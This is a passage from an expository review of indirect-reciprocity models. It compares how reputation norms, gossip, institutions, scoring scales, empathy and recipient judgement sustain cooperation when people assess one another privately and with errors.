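Hilbe and colleagues then let strategies spread by imitation among 50 players, who could follow one of the leading eight or play ALLC or ALLD. The ratio b/c was 5, players misperceived 5% of the actions they saw, and bystanders saw 90% of actions. New strategies appeared so rarely that each one either took over or died out before the next appeared.

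The fixation probabilities show how hard it is for a norm to get started. A single Staying player in a population of defectors takes over with probability 0.052, so it takes an average of about 1/0.052 ≈ 19 such newcomers for one to succeed. ALLC players appear among the defectors about as often as Staying players but almost never take over, so the total number of newcomers is about twice as large. The same calculation gives the number of rival newcomers needed to displace a norm that everyone follows.

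| Norm | Newcomers needed to replace ALLD | Rivals needed to displace the norm | Share of time the norm is played |
|---|---|---|---|
| L7 (Staying) | 19 | 7 ALLC | 24% |
| L1 | 23 | 10 ALLC | 30% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 59 | About 500 ALLC | 89% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | Over 1,000 | 10 ALLC | 0.5% |
| L4 | Over 1,000 | 8 ALLC | 0.1% |
| L5 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 of either kind | 0.5% |
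| L6 (Stern Judging) | Over 1,000 | 2 or 3 ALLD | Almost 0% |
| L8 (Judging) | 50 | 50 ALLD | 50% |

Staying gets started fastest, as it did under public assessment, but it is also the easiest of the first three norms to displace. ALLC players soon replace its followers, defectors replace the ALLC players almost at once, and the defectors remain until Staying gets started again. L1 goes through the same cycle. Consistent Standing takes about three times as long as Staying to get started but lasts far longer, so it is played 89% of the time. These figures count attempts but leave out the time a successful newcomer needs to spread, which the fixation probabilities don't show.

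Simple Standing's ability to resolve disagreements helps little here, because the norm rarely spreads among defectors. L8 is played half the time only because its followers always defect. They earn the same as ALLD players, so chance alone decides which of the two takes over, and each newcomer has a 1 in 50 probability of doing so.

Followers of L1 or Staying, together with ALLC players, make up about a third of the population over time, so average cooperation can't exceed a third. Consistent Standing is common, but its followers often disagree, and Hilbe and colleagues report that it rarely brings average cooperation above 65%. Even if everyone follows it and sees every action, cooperation falls below 70% once players misperceive more than 5% of actions.

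### Agreement or protection against ALLC

The label that determines whether disagreements grow also affects how well a norm resists invasion by players who always cooperate (ALLC). Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) found this in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* by calculating reputations and payoffs for all eight norms when everyone sees every action but observers sometimes assign the wrong label.

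Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, which let good people help bad ones without blame, almost everyone cooperates when wrong labels are rare. But if wrong labels are the only errors, these norms can keep out both ALLC and ALLD only when b/c is between 1 and 2. Under Simple Standing, for example, if observers assign the wrong label with a small probability e, each discriminator looks bad to about a share 2e of the population. Half of this comes directly from wrong labels, and half from the refusals they cause. An ALLC player never refuses, so only a share e thinks badly of them. Compared with discriminators, ALLC players therefore gain b in an extra share e of encounters and lose c in an extra share 2e, so they do better once b is more than twice c. A larger benefit usually makes cooperation easier to sustain, but here it makes unconditional helpers more successful.

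Under L2 and L5, ALLC players lose their good reputation with anyone who thinks they have helped a bad person. These norms resist ALLC over a wider range of benefits, but they also spread disagreement, so cooperation reaches only about 80% even when wrong labels are rare. L6 (Stern Judging) and L8 are equally strict about helping bad people but have no equivalent way to stop disagreement from spreading, so people help in at most half of encounters. ALLD players can always invade under L6, and under L8 they can invade unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10.

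This agrees with the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, where b/c was 5 and ALLC players easily displaced L1, L3, L4 and Staying, but not L2 (Consistent Standing) or L5. L5 still failed because it could not begin to spread among defectors. Apart from L8, whose followers end up helping nobody, only Consistent Standing both resists ALLC and does not give defectors a good reputation for refusing to help one another.

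Consistent Standing's success depends on which rivals the model includes. Hilbe and colleagues also tested newcomers whose norm differed from it in a single label or action. When the benefit of helping was between about 1.5 and 5 times the cost, Consistent Standing resisted both ALLC and ALLD, but one of these newcomers could invade. That newcomer differed only in labelling a good person bad for refusing to help a bad one.

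The results for L1 and Staying depend on how often players try new strategies. When players picked a strategy at random in 1% to 10% of updates, these two norms produced more cooperation than any norm did when random choices were rarer. Their followers then coexisted for long periods with ALLC players, who always cooperate, although defectors could still end this coexistence by chance.

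## How much agreement does cooperation need, and how much gossip produces it?

Stern Judging is among the best rules when everyone agrees on reputations and among the worst when people judge independently. Most real groups fall between these extremes, because people witness some of the same events and talk about the rest. In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) put public and private assessment on one scale, which lets researchers calculate how much agreement each rule needs to sustain cooperation.

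### Two numbers instead of a whole image matrix

Their scale uses the share of all opinions that are good, h, and the chance that a second person thinks well of someone if a first person does, h_G. These two numbers determine a third, h_B, which is the chance that the second person thinks well of someone the first thinks is bad. This is because the chance that the first person thinks well of someone and the second does not, h(1 − h_G), equals the chance of the reverse, (1 − h)h_B.

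The solitary observation model, in which a single random observer sees each act, is at one end of the scale. Two people's opinions of a third are then based on different acts and are statistically independent, so h_G = h. Public assessment, where h_G = 1 and h_B = 0, is at the other end. Models in which several people watch the same act, or in which people gossip, lie in between.

Cooperation depends on how far h_G exceeds h, not on how often two people agree. Under Simple Standing with solitary observation and 2% wrong labels, 87.5% of opinions are good, so two people agree on 78% of other people. But they would agree just as often if each assigned good labels at random at that rate, so knowing one person's opinion doesn't help predict the other's.

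### Why discriminating does not pay when opinions are independent

Suppose Alice is the donor, Bob is the recipient and Charlie is watching. Charlie may later have to decide whether to help Alice, so she cares about his opinion of her, which depends partly on what he thinks of Bob. Ideally, she would help Bob if Charlie thinks Bob is good and refuse if Charlie thinks Bob is bad. But when opinions are independent, she can't infer Charlie's view of Bob from her own, so she has no reason to act on hers and should either always help or never help.

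The proof makes this precise. Let everyone be a discriminator except one newcomer, who helps a fraction p of the time. Let Δ_G be how much helping, compared with refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good label from an observer who thinks the recipient is good. Let Δ_B be the same quantity for an observer who thinks the recipient is bad. The observer thinks the recipient is good with probability h, whatever the newcomer thinks, so the newcomer's payoff is

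π = [b(hΔ_G + (1 − h)Δ_B) − c] × p + a constant

The formula is linear in p, so its value is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. Discriminating only produces a p between the two. The table shows the formula's results for four rules with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% of labels wrong.

| Assessment rule | Good opinions (h) | Extra chance of a good label from helping | Best strategy for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 50% | 0.96 | ALLC |
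| Simple Standing | 87.5% | 0.84 | ALLC |
| Shunning | 2% | 0.02 | ALLD |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 0 | ALLD |

Under Simple Standing, discriminators earn 3.5 per round, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, while a newcomer who always cooperates (ALLC) earns 3.9. Under Stern Judging, helping and refusing are equally likely to earn a good label, so a donor who helps loses payoff and gains nothing in return.

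The line can also be flat, as under Generous Scoring, where every strategy earns the same. Under any rule, a newcomer who helps at random exactly as often as discriminators do will earn the same as they do, because observers cannot distinguish the two. In simulations of Simple Standing where all 100 players watched every act, however, such random helpers earned less than discriminators.

Murase and Hilbe extend the argument to reputations with more than two values and to more complex strategies. But the argument applies only to populations with at most two strategies at a time, so it does not rule out cooperation by a mixture of strategies. Isamu Okada, Tatsuya Sasaki and Yutaka Nakai had found that Simple Standing players and ALLC players can coexist under solitary observation and keep out defectors. Whether such a mixture could also withstand random helpers is unknown.

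### Two conditions for stability

If opinions are correlated, Alice's view of Bob tells her something about Charlie's. When she thinks Bob is good, Charlie agrees with probability h_G. When she thinks Bob is bad, Charlie thinks he is good with probability h_B. Discriminators are stable against every other action rule when

h_G Δ_G + (1 − h_G) Δ_B > c/b

h_B Δ_G + (1 − h_B) Δ_B < c/b

The first condition makes it worthwhile to help people Alice thinks are good, and the second makes it worthwhile to refuse people she thinks are bad. With independent opinions, the conditions cannot both hold, because their left-hand sides are equal and one must be above c/b while the other must be below it. With h_G = 1 and h_B = 0, the conditions become those for public assessment, which Murase and Hilbe (2023) had already worked out in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*.

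The two conditions cover only newcomers who act differently but judge by the same rule, so a newcomer with a different assessment rule might still invade a norm that meets both.

### When everyone watches the same acts

Players who watch the same acts agree much more under some rules than under others. With 100 players who all see every act and assign 2% of labels wrongly, h_G is about 0.98 under Simple Standing but only 0.5 under Stern Judging, because under Stern Judging players who disagree about a recipient also come to disagree about the donor.

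For Stern Judging, the first condition becomes

b/c > 1 / [(2h_G − 1)(1 − 2e)]

At h_G = 0.5, no benefit is large enough to make discriminators stable. With 2% errors, they become stable at h_G = 0.60 if b/c is 5, and at 0.76 if b/c is 2. The second condition always holds, so ALLC players can never invade and a larger benefit always helps.

Simple Standing has both a lower and an upper limit:

1 / [(1 − 2e)h_G] < b/c < 1 / [(1 − 2e)h_B]

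When everyone watches and errors are rare, the lower limit is close to 1 and the upper limit is close to 2. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the same limits in their paper on the leading eight.

The upper limit is about 2 because h_B is about one half. Under Simple Standing, about half of all bad opinions come from wrong labels, which few others share, and the other half come from refusals, which nearly everyone condemns. So when Alice thinks Bob is bad, refusing to cooperate with him saves her c but gives her about a one-in-two chance of losing a good reputation worth b.

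The upper limit depends on which newcomers the model includes. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) had everyone act as a discriminator but let newcomers judge by any of the 16 rules up to second order. With 10% wrong labels, Simple Standing resisted all 15 alternatives when b/c was between about 1.9 and 4.4. Image Scoring could invade below that range, and people who label everyone good could invade above it.

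People who label everyone good differ from ALLC players because they sometimes label someone bad by mistake and then refuse to help, which damages their own reputations. Using true ALLC players in the same model lowers the upper limit from 4.4 to about 2.2.

Stern Judging failed at every value of b/c, because people who label everyone bad, and so hardly ever help, could always invade. Shunning was stable over a narrow range, but with almost no cooperation.

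A rule between Simple Standing and Stern Judging can do better than either. Murase and Hilbe simulated observers who approve about half the time when someone helps a bad person. Under this rule, around 90% of opinions were good, and discriminators were stable over a wide range of benefits. The range narrowed as fewer people saw each act and disappeared as that number fell to one.

### How long do people have to gossip?

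Many models of public assessment assume that gossip quickly brings everyone to the same opinion. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much gossip this takes. In their model, everyone plays with everyone else, and each person then privately judges each donor on one randomly chosen act. T rounds of gossip follow. In each round, everyone picks a random peer for each person being judged and adopts that peer's opinion of them. Private judgement and gossip then alternate until reputations settle.

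Copying does not, on average, make opinions of anyone better or worse. It makes them more alike, because two people must agree about Bob once their opinions of him trace back to the same person. In a population of N people, the chance that two people copy the same peer in a given round is 1/N. The chance that their opinions still have separate origins after T rounds is (1 − 1/N)^T, or approximately e^(−T/N). Gossip therefore multiplies disagreement by

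e^(−τ), where τ = T/N

In a group of 100, τ = 1 means that each person replaces their opinion of everyone else 100 times, once per round, before judging for themselves again. Halving disagreement takes 69 rounds (τ = 0.69).

Under Stern Judging, discriminators are stable only if τ exceeds a critical duration. Writing r for b/c, and assuming that donors always act as they intend,

τ* = ln{ [2 − r / (r − 1/(2(1 − e)))] × r / (r − 1/(1 − 2e)) }

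The benefit must also satisfy r > 1/(1 − 2e), as it must under public assessment. With e = 0.02, the critical duration is 0.32 for r = 2 and 0.11 for r = 5. If donors also fail to help 2% of the time, these values rise to 0.34 and 0.12.

Combining the gossip model with the two stability conditions gives the corresponding gossip durations for Simple Standing. The table also shows how often people help at the critical duration.

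| Assessment rule | b/c | Critical duration τ* | Rounds in a group of 100 | Cooperation at τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 2 | 0.32 | 32 | 67% |
| Stern Judging | 5 | 0.11 | 11 | 56% |
| Simple Standing | 2 | 0.61 | 61 | 96% |
| Simple Standing | 5 | 1.54 | 154 | 97.5% |

When the benefit of helping is larger, Stern Judging needs less gossip but Simple Standing needs more. Under Stern Judging, gossip has to protect discriminators from defectors, who do worse against discriminators as the benefit grows. Under Simple Standing, it has to protect them from ALLC players, who do better as the benefit grows. Too little gossip is also less serious under Simple Standing, because a mixture of discriminators and ALLC players may still keep defectors out.

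Stability alone doesn't guarantee much cooperation. At b/c = 5, Stern Judging becomes stable when people help in only 56% of encounters. Reaching 90% takes τ = 0.77, about seven times as much gossip as stability requires. By the model's equations, reputations at that level take about 3.5 private reassessments to settle, compared with 1 when there is no gossip or when gossip produces complete agreement.

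Reducing mistakes only slightly reduces how much gossip cooperation needs. Cutting wrong labels from 2% to almost none lowers the critical duration at b/c = 5 from 0.113 to 0.105. People in this model judge a donor on different acts, and under Stern Judging their existing disagreements lead to new ones even if nobody makes another mistake.

Gossip also doesn't solve the problem of getting cooperation started. With b/c = 5 and τ = 0.4, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that populations ended up with either discriminators or defectors, depending on the initial mix. Without gossip, they always ended up with defectors.

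### One source instead of many

The number of gossip rounds needed grows in proportion to the population. At b/c = 5, Stern Judging requires 11 rounds between private judgements in a group of 100, but 113 in a group of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit the size of cooperative groups.

That limit applies to gossip between random peers. Kawakatsu and colleagues also modelled a single source, a randomly chosen person whom everyone else can consult. For each opinion, a person adopts the source's view with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own. Two people are sure to agree if both consulted the source, which happens with probability Q², so disagreement falls by a factor of 1 − Q². This has the same effect as peer gossip of duration

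τ = −ln(1 − Q²)

How often people need to consult a shared source does not depend on population size. Under Stern Judging with 2% wrong labels, they need to consult it 33% of the time at b/c = 5 and 52% of the time at b/c = 2. A shared source can therefore produce agreement in large populations where peer gossip would take too long.

### Mistakes and lies in gossip

Gossip can also spread false information. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review of research on reputation, lists dishonest gossip among the field's unsolved problems.

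Random mistakes do more damage when opinions pass through many people. If listeners mishear one report in a hundred, turning good into bad or bad into good, the gap between the share of people who think well of someone and one half shrinks by 2% with each round of gossip. After 32 rounds, which is enough for Stern Judging at b/c = 2 if gossip is accurate, nearly half of the original gap is gone. More gossip therefore produces more agreement but preserves less information about what people did. Consulting a single source avoids much of this loss because each opinion is passed on only once.

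Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip, in which people spread false reports in a consistent direction, can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. Bias can increase agreement while making reputations less accurate. If gossips usually turn bad reports into good ones, most people end up with good reputations, so people disagree less, but defectors become harder to recognise.

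### When is it worth listening to an institution?

A public institution can act as a permanent shared source of reputations by watching what people do and broadcasting one verdict on each person. Arunas Radzvilavicius, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin studied such a system in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021). If everyone accepts the broadcasts, assessment is public, and even an inaccurate institution can sustain cooperation, because everyone shares its mistakes.

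Whether people have a reason to listen depends on whether others listen too. Murase and Hilbe show that a discriminator earns more when their opinions match those of observers. The single-source model makes it possible to calculate how much more. Suppose that others consult the institution with probability Q, and compare someone who always consults it with someone who never does. Under Stern Judging, the difference in payoff per round is

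b(1 − 2e) × 2h(1 − h) × Q

Two people who judge independently disagree about a recipient with probability 2h(1 − h). A donor who consults the institution resolves this disagreement only if the observer has consulted it too, which happens with probability Q. Apart from errors, the donor then gets a good label instead of a bad one, which is worth b to the donor.

With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, consulting the institution is worth nothing if nobody else does. It is worth 0.24 per round if others consult it 10% of the time, and about 1.1 if they consult it half the time. The value falls to about 0.22 at 95%, because nearly everyone then has a good reputation and there is little to disagree about.

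If listening to the institution is free, any initial audience gives others a reason to join. If listening costs 0.3 per round, in time or fees, it is worthwhile only when others already consult the institution more than about one time in eight. Below that level the audience shrinks to nothing, and above it the audience grows until others consult the institution about 86% of the time, when listening is no longer worth 0.3.

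## Which changes to the rule make private judgement work?

Gossip and institutions bring opinions into agreement through communication. Other researchers have instead changed how each person judges, without any communication. Most of these changes make observers slower to condemn, which protects a donor who looked bad by mistake but may also protect a real defector.

To compare the changes, suppose an observer misperceives 5% of acts and watches a defector refuse to help people the observer thinks are good. If the observer uses two labels and judges on a single act, it takes about 1.05 refusals on average to label the defector bad. The corresponding figures below are calculated from each mechanism, not measured in simulations.

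### Forgiving at random

In direct reciprocity, a player who occasionally helps a partner who has just defected can stop one mistake from turning into endless retaliation. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Laura Schmid, Pouya Shati and colleagues tested whether two forms of such generosity make the leading eight work under private judgement. Under assessment generosity, an observer who should label a donor bad sometimes labels them good. Under action generosity, a donor who should refuse sometimes helps.

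The table shows the opinions of 30 L1 players in a group with 30 ALLC and 30 ALLD players. Observers misperceive 5% of acts, and generous players forgive 5% of the time.

| Opinion of L1 players | No generosity | Assessment generosity | Action generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think another L1 player is bad | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Think a defector is good | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity made both kinds of misjudgement more common. If Dave privately forgives a defector, Carol doesn't know about it. When she refuses to help the defector, Dave labels her bad for turning away someone he considers good, so his pardon has the same effect as a mistake. Action generosity avoids this because everyone can see the help, but the donor loses c each time and some of the help goes to defectors.

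Neither form of generosity helped L1 to spread. With 50 players copying one another, everyone played ALLD 65.8% of the time without generosity, 67.0% with action generosity and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Action generosity helped Staying a little, raising its share of the time from 24.3% to 27.4%. Consistent Standing did best with no generosity, and the other five norms failed in every combination.

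Generous Scoring avoids the problem because helping always earns a good label. Under several of the leading eight rules, a donor who helps gives up c and may also lose their good label with anyone who thinks the recipient is bad.

Assessment generosity of 5% slightly delays recognition of a defector, with the observer needing about 1.11 refusals instead of 1.05. The greater harm comes later, because each further refusal gives the defector another chance to be judged good. Action generosity does not delay the bad label, but one in twenty donors who consider the defector bad will help anyway.

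### Scores instead of labels

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the leading eight but replaces the two labels with a scale. Each player privately gives everyone else a whole-number score from −5 to 5. A favourable verdict raises the score by one and an unfavourable verdict lowers it by one, within these limits. Players still need labels to apply the norm, so they treat anyone with a score of 0 or more as good.

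If Dave gives Bob a score of 4 and then misreads one of Bob's acts, the score drops to 3. Dave still considers Bob good, still helps him, and still approves of others who help him, so the mistake doesn't spread.

The next table compares the two systems in evolving populations of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Players see 90% of acts and misperceive 5%. The figures for two labels repeat those of Hilbe and colleagues.

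| Norm | Share of time, two labels | Share of time, scores | Cooperation, two labels | Cooperation, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30% | Over 80% | About a third at most | Almost 90% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 89% | Over 80% | Rarely above 65% | Almost 90% |
| L7 (Staying) | 24% | Over 80% | About a third at most | Almost 90% |
| L8 (Judging) | 50% | Almost 70% | None | Over 50% |

When players misperceived 10% of acts, cooperation stayed above 80% under the first three norms. The other four norms, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, still lost to defectors. As with two labels, these norms let defectors improve their reputations by refusing to help one another. Schmid and colleagues call such norms gullible. To the principles behind the leading eight, they add that observers must never approve when one bad player refuses to help another.

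Scores help the successful norms replace ALLD but do not protect them from ALLC. A single ALLC player takes over a population of norm followers about as often as chance alone would predict, and defectors then replace the ALLC players, as before. But because followers now recognise one another and pick out defectors more accurately, they take over from ALLD much more often, and cooperation soon returns.

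Schmid and colleagues also measured how long a group that uses scores from −3 to 3 takes to recover from one disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. Recovery time grows in proportion to group size, at about 1 round per player for L1, L3, L4 and L7 and about 1.3 for the other four. A group of 50 therefore needs roughly 50 or 65 rounds, depending on the norm. With two labels, Stern Judging needs 175, so the norms that spread disagreement under two labels improve the most.

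The same cushion also protects real defectors, but only those with a good record. Newcomers start at 0, so a single refusal makes them bad, just as it would with two labels. Someone with a score of 5 who stops helping must lose six points to become bad, which takes about 6.6 witnessed refusals on average when 5% of acts are misperceived. However, a defector at the bottom of the scale needs a run of lucky misreadings to look good again, whereas with two labels one is enough.

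The evolutionary results leave out most of that delay's effect on payoffs. For each mix of strategies, the simulation ran for five million rounds, or 100,000 turns as donor per player, before payoffs were compared. A few extra gifts to a lapsed helper barely change an average over that many turns, but they would matter if each player had only 50.

Even so, cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of levels. Schmid and colleagues suggest that a long scale makes players keep helping defectors. Going from two levels to three also hurt Consistent Standing, whose share of time fell from 89% to 46%. The threshold between good and bad mattered less. Any threshold from −2 to 4 gave similar results, but one near the bottom of the scale, which lets players with good reputations lose many points before they count as bad, reduced cooperation.

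### Look twice, forgive once

An observer can also keep the two labels but look at more than one act before choosing a label. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), each observer privately samples M of a donor's actions, judges each by the usual rule, and labels the donor good if a large enough share pass. In the main example, called "look twice, forgive once", M = 2 and the donor needs at least one good act out of the two.

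If p is the chance that a randomly chosen act passes, the donor gets a good label with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose that donors fail to help 2% of the time and observers assess 2% of acts wrongly. In a population of discriminators where nearly everyone is good, about 4% of acts look bad. The chance that both sampled acts look bad is then under 0.2%. Good opinions settle at 99.8% under Image Scoring, compared with 34% when observers look once. Under Stern Judging they also settle at 99.8%, up from 50%. (The cooperation rates in the paper count intended help, so about 2% of these attempts still fail.)

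Private judgement works only if observers are forgiving. Observers who look twice and demand two good acts do worse than those who look once, because a second look gives them another chance to see a mistake.

With a second look, Murase and Hilbe's argument that discriminating cannot benefit a donor when opinions are independent also no longer applies, because the chance of a good label stops rising linearly with how often the donor helps. A donor who already passes nearly every time gains almost nothing from helping a little more, so they can do better by withholding help from the few people who look bad.

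But withholding help at random can earn just as high a payoff. With b = 5, c = 1 and Image Scoring, a newcomer in the model earns the most by helping 93% of the time without looking at reputations. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that such random helpers can invade when they help between 80% and 100% of the time. A population that also includes a few strict discriminators, who demand two good acts, can keep them out, and the two kinds of discriminator together still cooperate about 99.5% of the time.

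Unconditional helpers (ALLC) are a slightly weaker threat in theory. By the same equations, an ALLC player among discriminators earns only about 0.001 less per round than they do, because discriminators have hardly anyone to refuse. That difference is enough to keep ALLC out of the model's infinite population, but in a group of 50 it would have almost no effect compared with chance.

The rule also needs a substantial group of discriminators to get started. In a population of defectors under Stern Judging, defectors earn approval by refusing to help people who look bad, and two looks give them two chances to do so. About 62% of them pass as good, so a lone discriminator wastes help on most of the people it meets. For b/c = 5, discriminators must make up about 46% of the population before they out-earn defectors. Under Image Scoring the threshold is about 11%, roughly half of what it is with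 one look. These thresholds come from solving the paper's equations for a population without ALLC players.

Observing more acts helps only up to a point. When observers could use up to ten acts without a payoff penalty, the population usually settled on the smallest number above one that the model allowed. Observers who see more acts are more accurate and more willing to call others good, so players who observe fewer can occasionally refuse to help them without losing their own good reputation. The population settled on larger samples only when errors were common or the benefit was high. With three or more observed acts, reputations can settle at two different levels, and the published results assume that everyone starts out thinking well of everyone.

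Judging on the two latest acts slows the response to a defector, because an observer needs at least two refusals before turning against someone who used to help. Under Image Scoring, about 4% of observers judge a lifelong defector among discriminators to be good, twice as many as when they judge on one act. The rule is most lenient towards people who defect part of the time. If half of a donor's acts look good, observers judge the donor good three times out of four.

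### Taking the donor's point of view

Scores and second looks reduce disagreement about the recipient but don't remove it. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) addresses this disagreement directly, through empathetic observers who judge an action from another person's perspective. According to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, the observer applies the rule using the recipient's reputation as the donor sees it.

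Suppose Ann thinks Bob is bad and refuses to help him, while Dave thinks Bob is good. Under Stern Judging, Dave would normally label Ann bad. An empathetic Dave instead judges her refusal by her own view of Bob, finds it justified, and labels her good. Dave and Ann still disagree about Bob, but this no longer leads to a disagreement about Ann.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that empathy tends to increase cooperation by making unjustified refusals rarer. They also found that the best rule depends on how empathetic people are. The rules ranked highest in earlier work need a great deal of empathy, and different rules do best in populations with none.

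The effect of empathy under Stern Judging can be calculated by assuming that everyone is a discriminator, that opinions are independent apart from empathy, and that each observer takes the donor's view with probability E. With both error rates at 2%, the equations give the following levels.

| Chance of taking the donor's view (E) | Good opinions | Chance that a defector's next act earns a bad label |
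|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.11 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 94% |
| 1 | 96% | 94% |

At b/c = 5, a little empathy (E above about 0.11) is enough for discriminators to resist defectors, though cooperation is still low at that point. Taking the donor's view in a share E of judgements has the same effect on this rule as gossip that removes a share E of disagreements. Image Scoring gains nothing, because its observers never consult the recipient's reputation.

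The last column suggests that empathy speeds up the response to a defector. Without empathy, any given person sees half of the recipients as bad, so half of a defector's refusals look justified. When people judge with empathy, nearly everyone has a good reputation, so few refusals look justified.

This depends on observers knowing what donors think, which may be the main drawback. A defector has an incentive to say that the recipient deserved to be refused. If observers inferred the donor's opinion from the act, they would take every refusal as a sign that the donor thought the recipient was bad. Every refusal would then count as justified, and nobody could recognise a defector.

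### Allowing for one's own mistakes

People usually know that they sometimes misread a situation and that others sometimes fail to do what they intended. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, Bryce Morsky, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay model observers who account for both kinds of error. These observers combine what they saw with the error rates and the share of people they believe to be good.

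Take an observer who sees a donor refuse a good recipient under Simple Standing. Let g again be the share of good people, e the chance of misjudging an act, and ε the chance that an observer sees help when a donor meant to help. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the donor is good after all:

(1 − ε)g / [(1 − ε)g + (1 − e)(1 − g)]

The observer labels the donor good with this probability. If both error rates are 1% and 90% of people are good, the probability is about 15%. If 99% are good, it is 66%, because an honest mistake is then more likely than meeting one of the few bad people. Observers in a very cooperative population therefore excuse most refusals, including the real ones.

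Cooperation was lower under most rules. Under public assessment, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Staying can still support a population of mostly discriminators, but a few defectors survive among them. Shunning collapses, with every reputation falling to zero. Image Scoring is the exception. Discriminators no longer lose their good reputations every time they refuse to help, and all three strategies can coexist if there are enough discriminators at the start and errors are not too common. Image Scoring gives the same results under public and private assessment.

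Having observers allow for the chance that they misread an act does not help with the central problem of private judgement, because the damage comes from observers disagreeing with donors about recipients. Under Stern Judging, half of all opinions are still good and defectors still take over. Simple Standing can sustain cooperation under private assessment with this reasoning, though usually slightly less than without it.

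False beliefs about other people mostly make things worse. Optimists, who overestimate how many people are good, help too many defectors. Under Simple Standing, pessimists refuse to help people whom others consider good, so they lose their own good reputations and unconditional cooperators (ALLC) replace them. Total cooperation changes little until the pessimism is extreme, when discriminators refuse to help anyone and defectors replace them.

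Observers turn against a defector more slowly as the share of good people rises. With a 1% error rate, an observer needs about 1.2 refusals on average to turn against a defector when 90% of people are good, and about 3 when 99% are.

Much of this delay arises because observers in the model start each judgement from the share of good people in the whole population and ignore what they already thought of the donor. An observer who carried the first conclusion forward would put the chance that the donor is good at 66% after one refusal and 4% after a second. The poor results are therefore evidence against this version of Bayesian judgement, but weaker evidence against versions in which observers accumulate evidence about each person.

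### Judging people by how others treat them

All the rules so far change only the donor's reputation. But how a donor treats a recipient can also show an onlooker what the donor thinks of the recipient. In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (2026), Yukari Jessica Tham, a social psychologist at Kobe University, and her colleagues use this information by having observers judge both people after each encounter.

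According to Kobe University, "recipient image scoring" worked particularly well as a way of judging recipients. Under this rule, an observer labels someone good if they receive help and bad if they don't.

In the earlier group of 50, Dave alone wrongly thinks Bob is bad, everyone sees every act, and nobody makes another mistake. Suppose observers judge donors by Stern Judging and recipients by recipient image scoring, using the labels they held before the encounter. If Ann now helps Bob, Dave still labels her bad for helping a bad person, but he labels Bob good because Bob received help. Dave now disagrees with the others about Ann instead of Bob, so there is still only one disagreement. It ends when the person Dave currently misjudges is next the donor, which takes about 50 rounds on average, compared with 175 under Stern Judging alone.

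There is about a one in 50 chance that the whole group instead ends up wrongly agreeing that Bob is bad. This happens if Dave meets Bob first and refuses to help him. The others then label Dave bad for refusing a good person, and label Bob bad because he was refused.

Tham and colleagues also searched more than a million combinations of norms on the Fugaku supercomputer. They found 61 that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 update the recipient's reputation in some form, as well as the donor's. This supports updating the recipient's reputation more strongly than the success of one rule would, because it suggests that many ways of judging recipients can bring private opinions into agreement. Tham and colleagues do not think this makes gossip or institutions unnecessary, and suggest that the mechanisms may have evolved together.

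An earlier model shows that the benefit depends on opinions being private. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, assumed that everyone shares the same opinions. After each encounter, the population updates the donor's reputation with probability w and the recipient's otherwise. Of the 65,536 possible norms, 512 are stable and reach almost full cooperation when errors are rare and b/c is above 1/w. All 512 judge donors by one of the leading eight, so updating the recipient's reputation is optional under public assessment.

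Judging recipients as well as donors can reduce cooperation. Under recipient image scoring, one failed attempt to help can give the recipient a bad reputation. Others then refuse to help that person, which confirms the bad label, and the recipient can recover only by acting as a donor. With both error rates at 1% and equal weight on donors and recipients (w = 1/2), Glaubitz and Fu's formulas give a cooperation rate of about 95%, compared with 97% when observers judge only donors. A wrongly labelled person needs about two updates to recover, compared with one when only donors are judged.

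Some of the 512 norms are more forgiving and label a bad person good once a good donor has refused to help them. This raises cooperation to as much as 97.5% in the same example. But defectors also become good again each time someone refuses them, without ever helping anyone. At w = 1/2 they have a good reputation half the time, and cooperation is stable only if b is more than twice c. Recipient image scoring avoids this weakness because a refusal leaves the defector bad.

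Glaubitz and Fu then let the weight w evolve. Under norms that condemn helping people with bad reputations, populations that start with too much weight on how others treat a person drift towards judging people by that alone. People's own behaviour then stops affecting their reputations, and defectors take over. Under norms that excuse such help, the weight settles at an intermediate value wherever it starts.

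Judging from its mechanism, recipient image scoring should speed up the response to a real defector under private assessment. An observer who missed the defector's own acts can still learn from seeing someone else refuse them, so a bad reputation can spread without gossip. But this also harms the defector's victims. When a defector refuses Carol, onlookers label the defector bad for refusing and Carol bad for being refused, and they will then refuse Carol too.

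In the account from Kobe University, Tham warns that the tendency that aligns opinions could also contribute to exclusion and bullying, if people treat someone badly only because they see others do so. Tham adds that experiments are needed to test whether people actually form opinions this way.

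## Which rules spread when people can choose among them?

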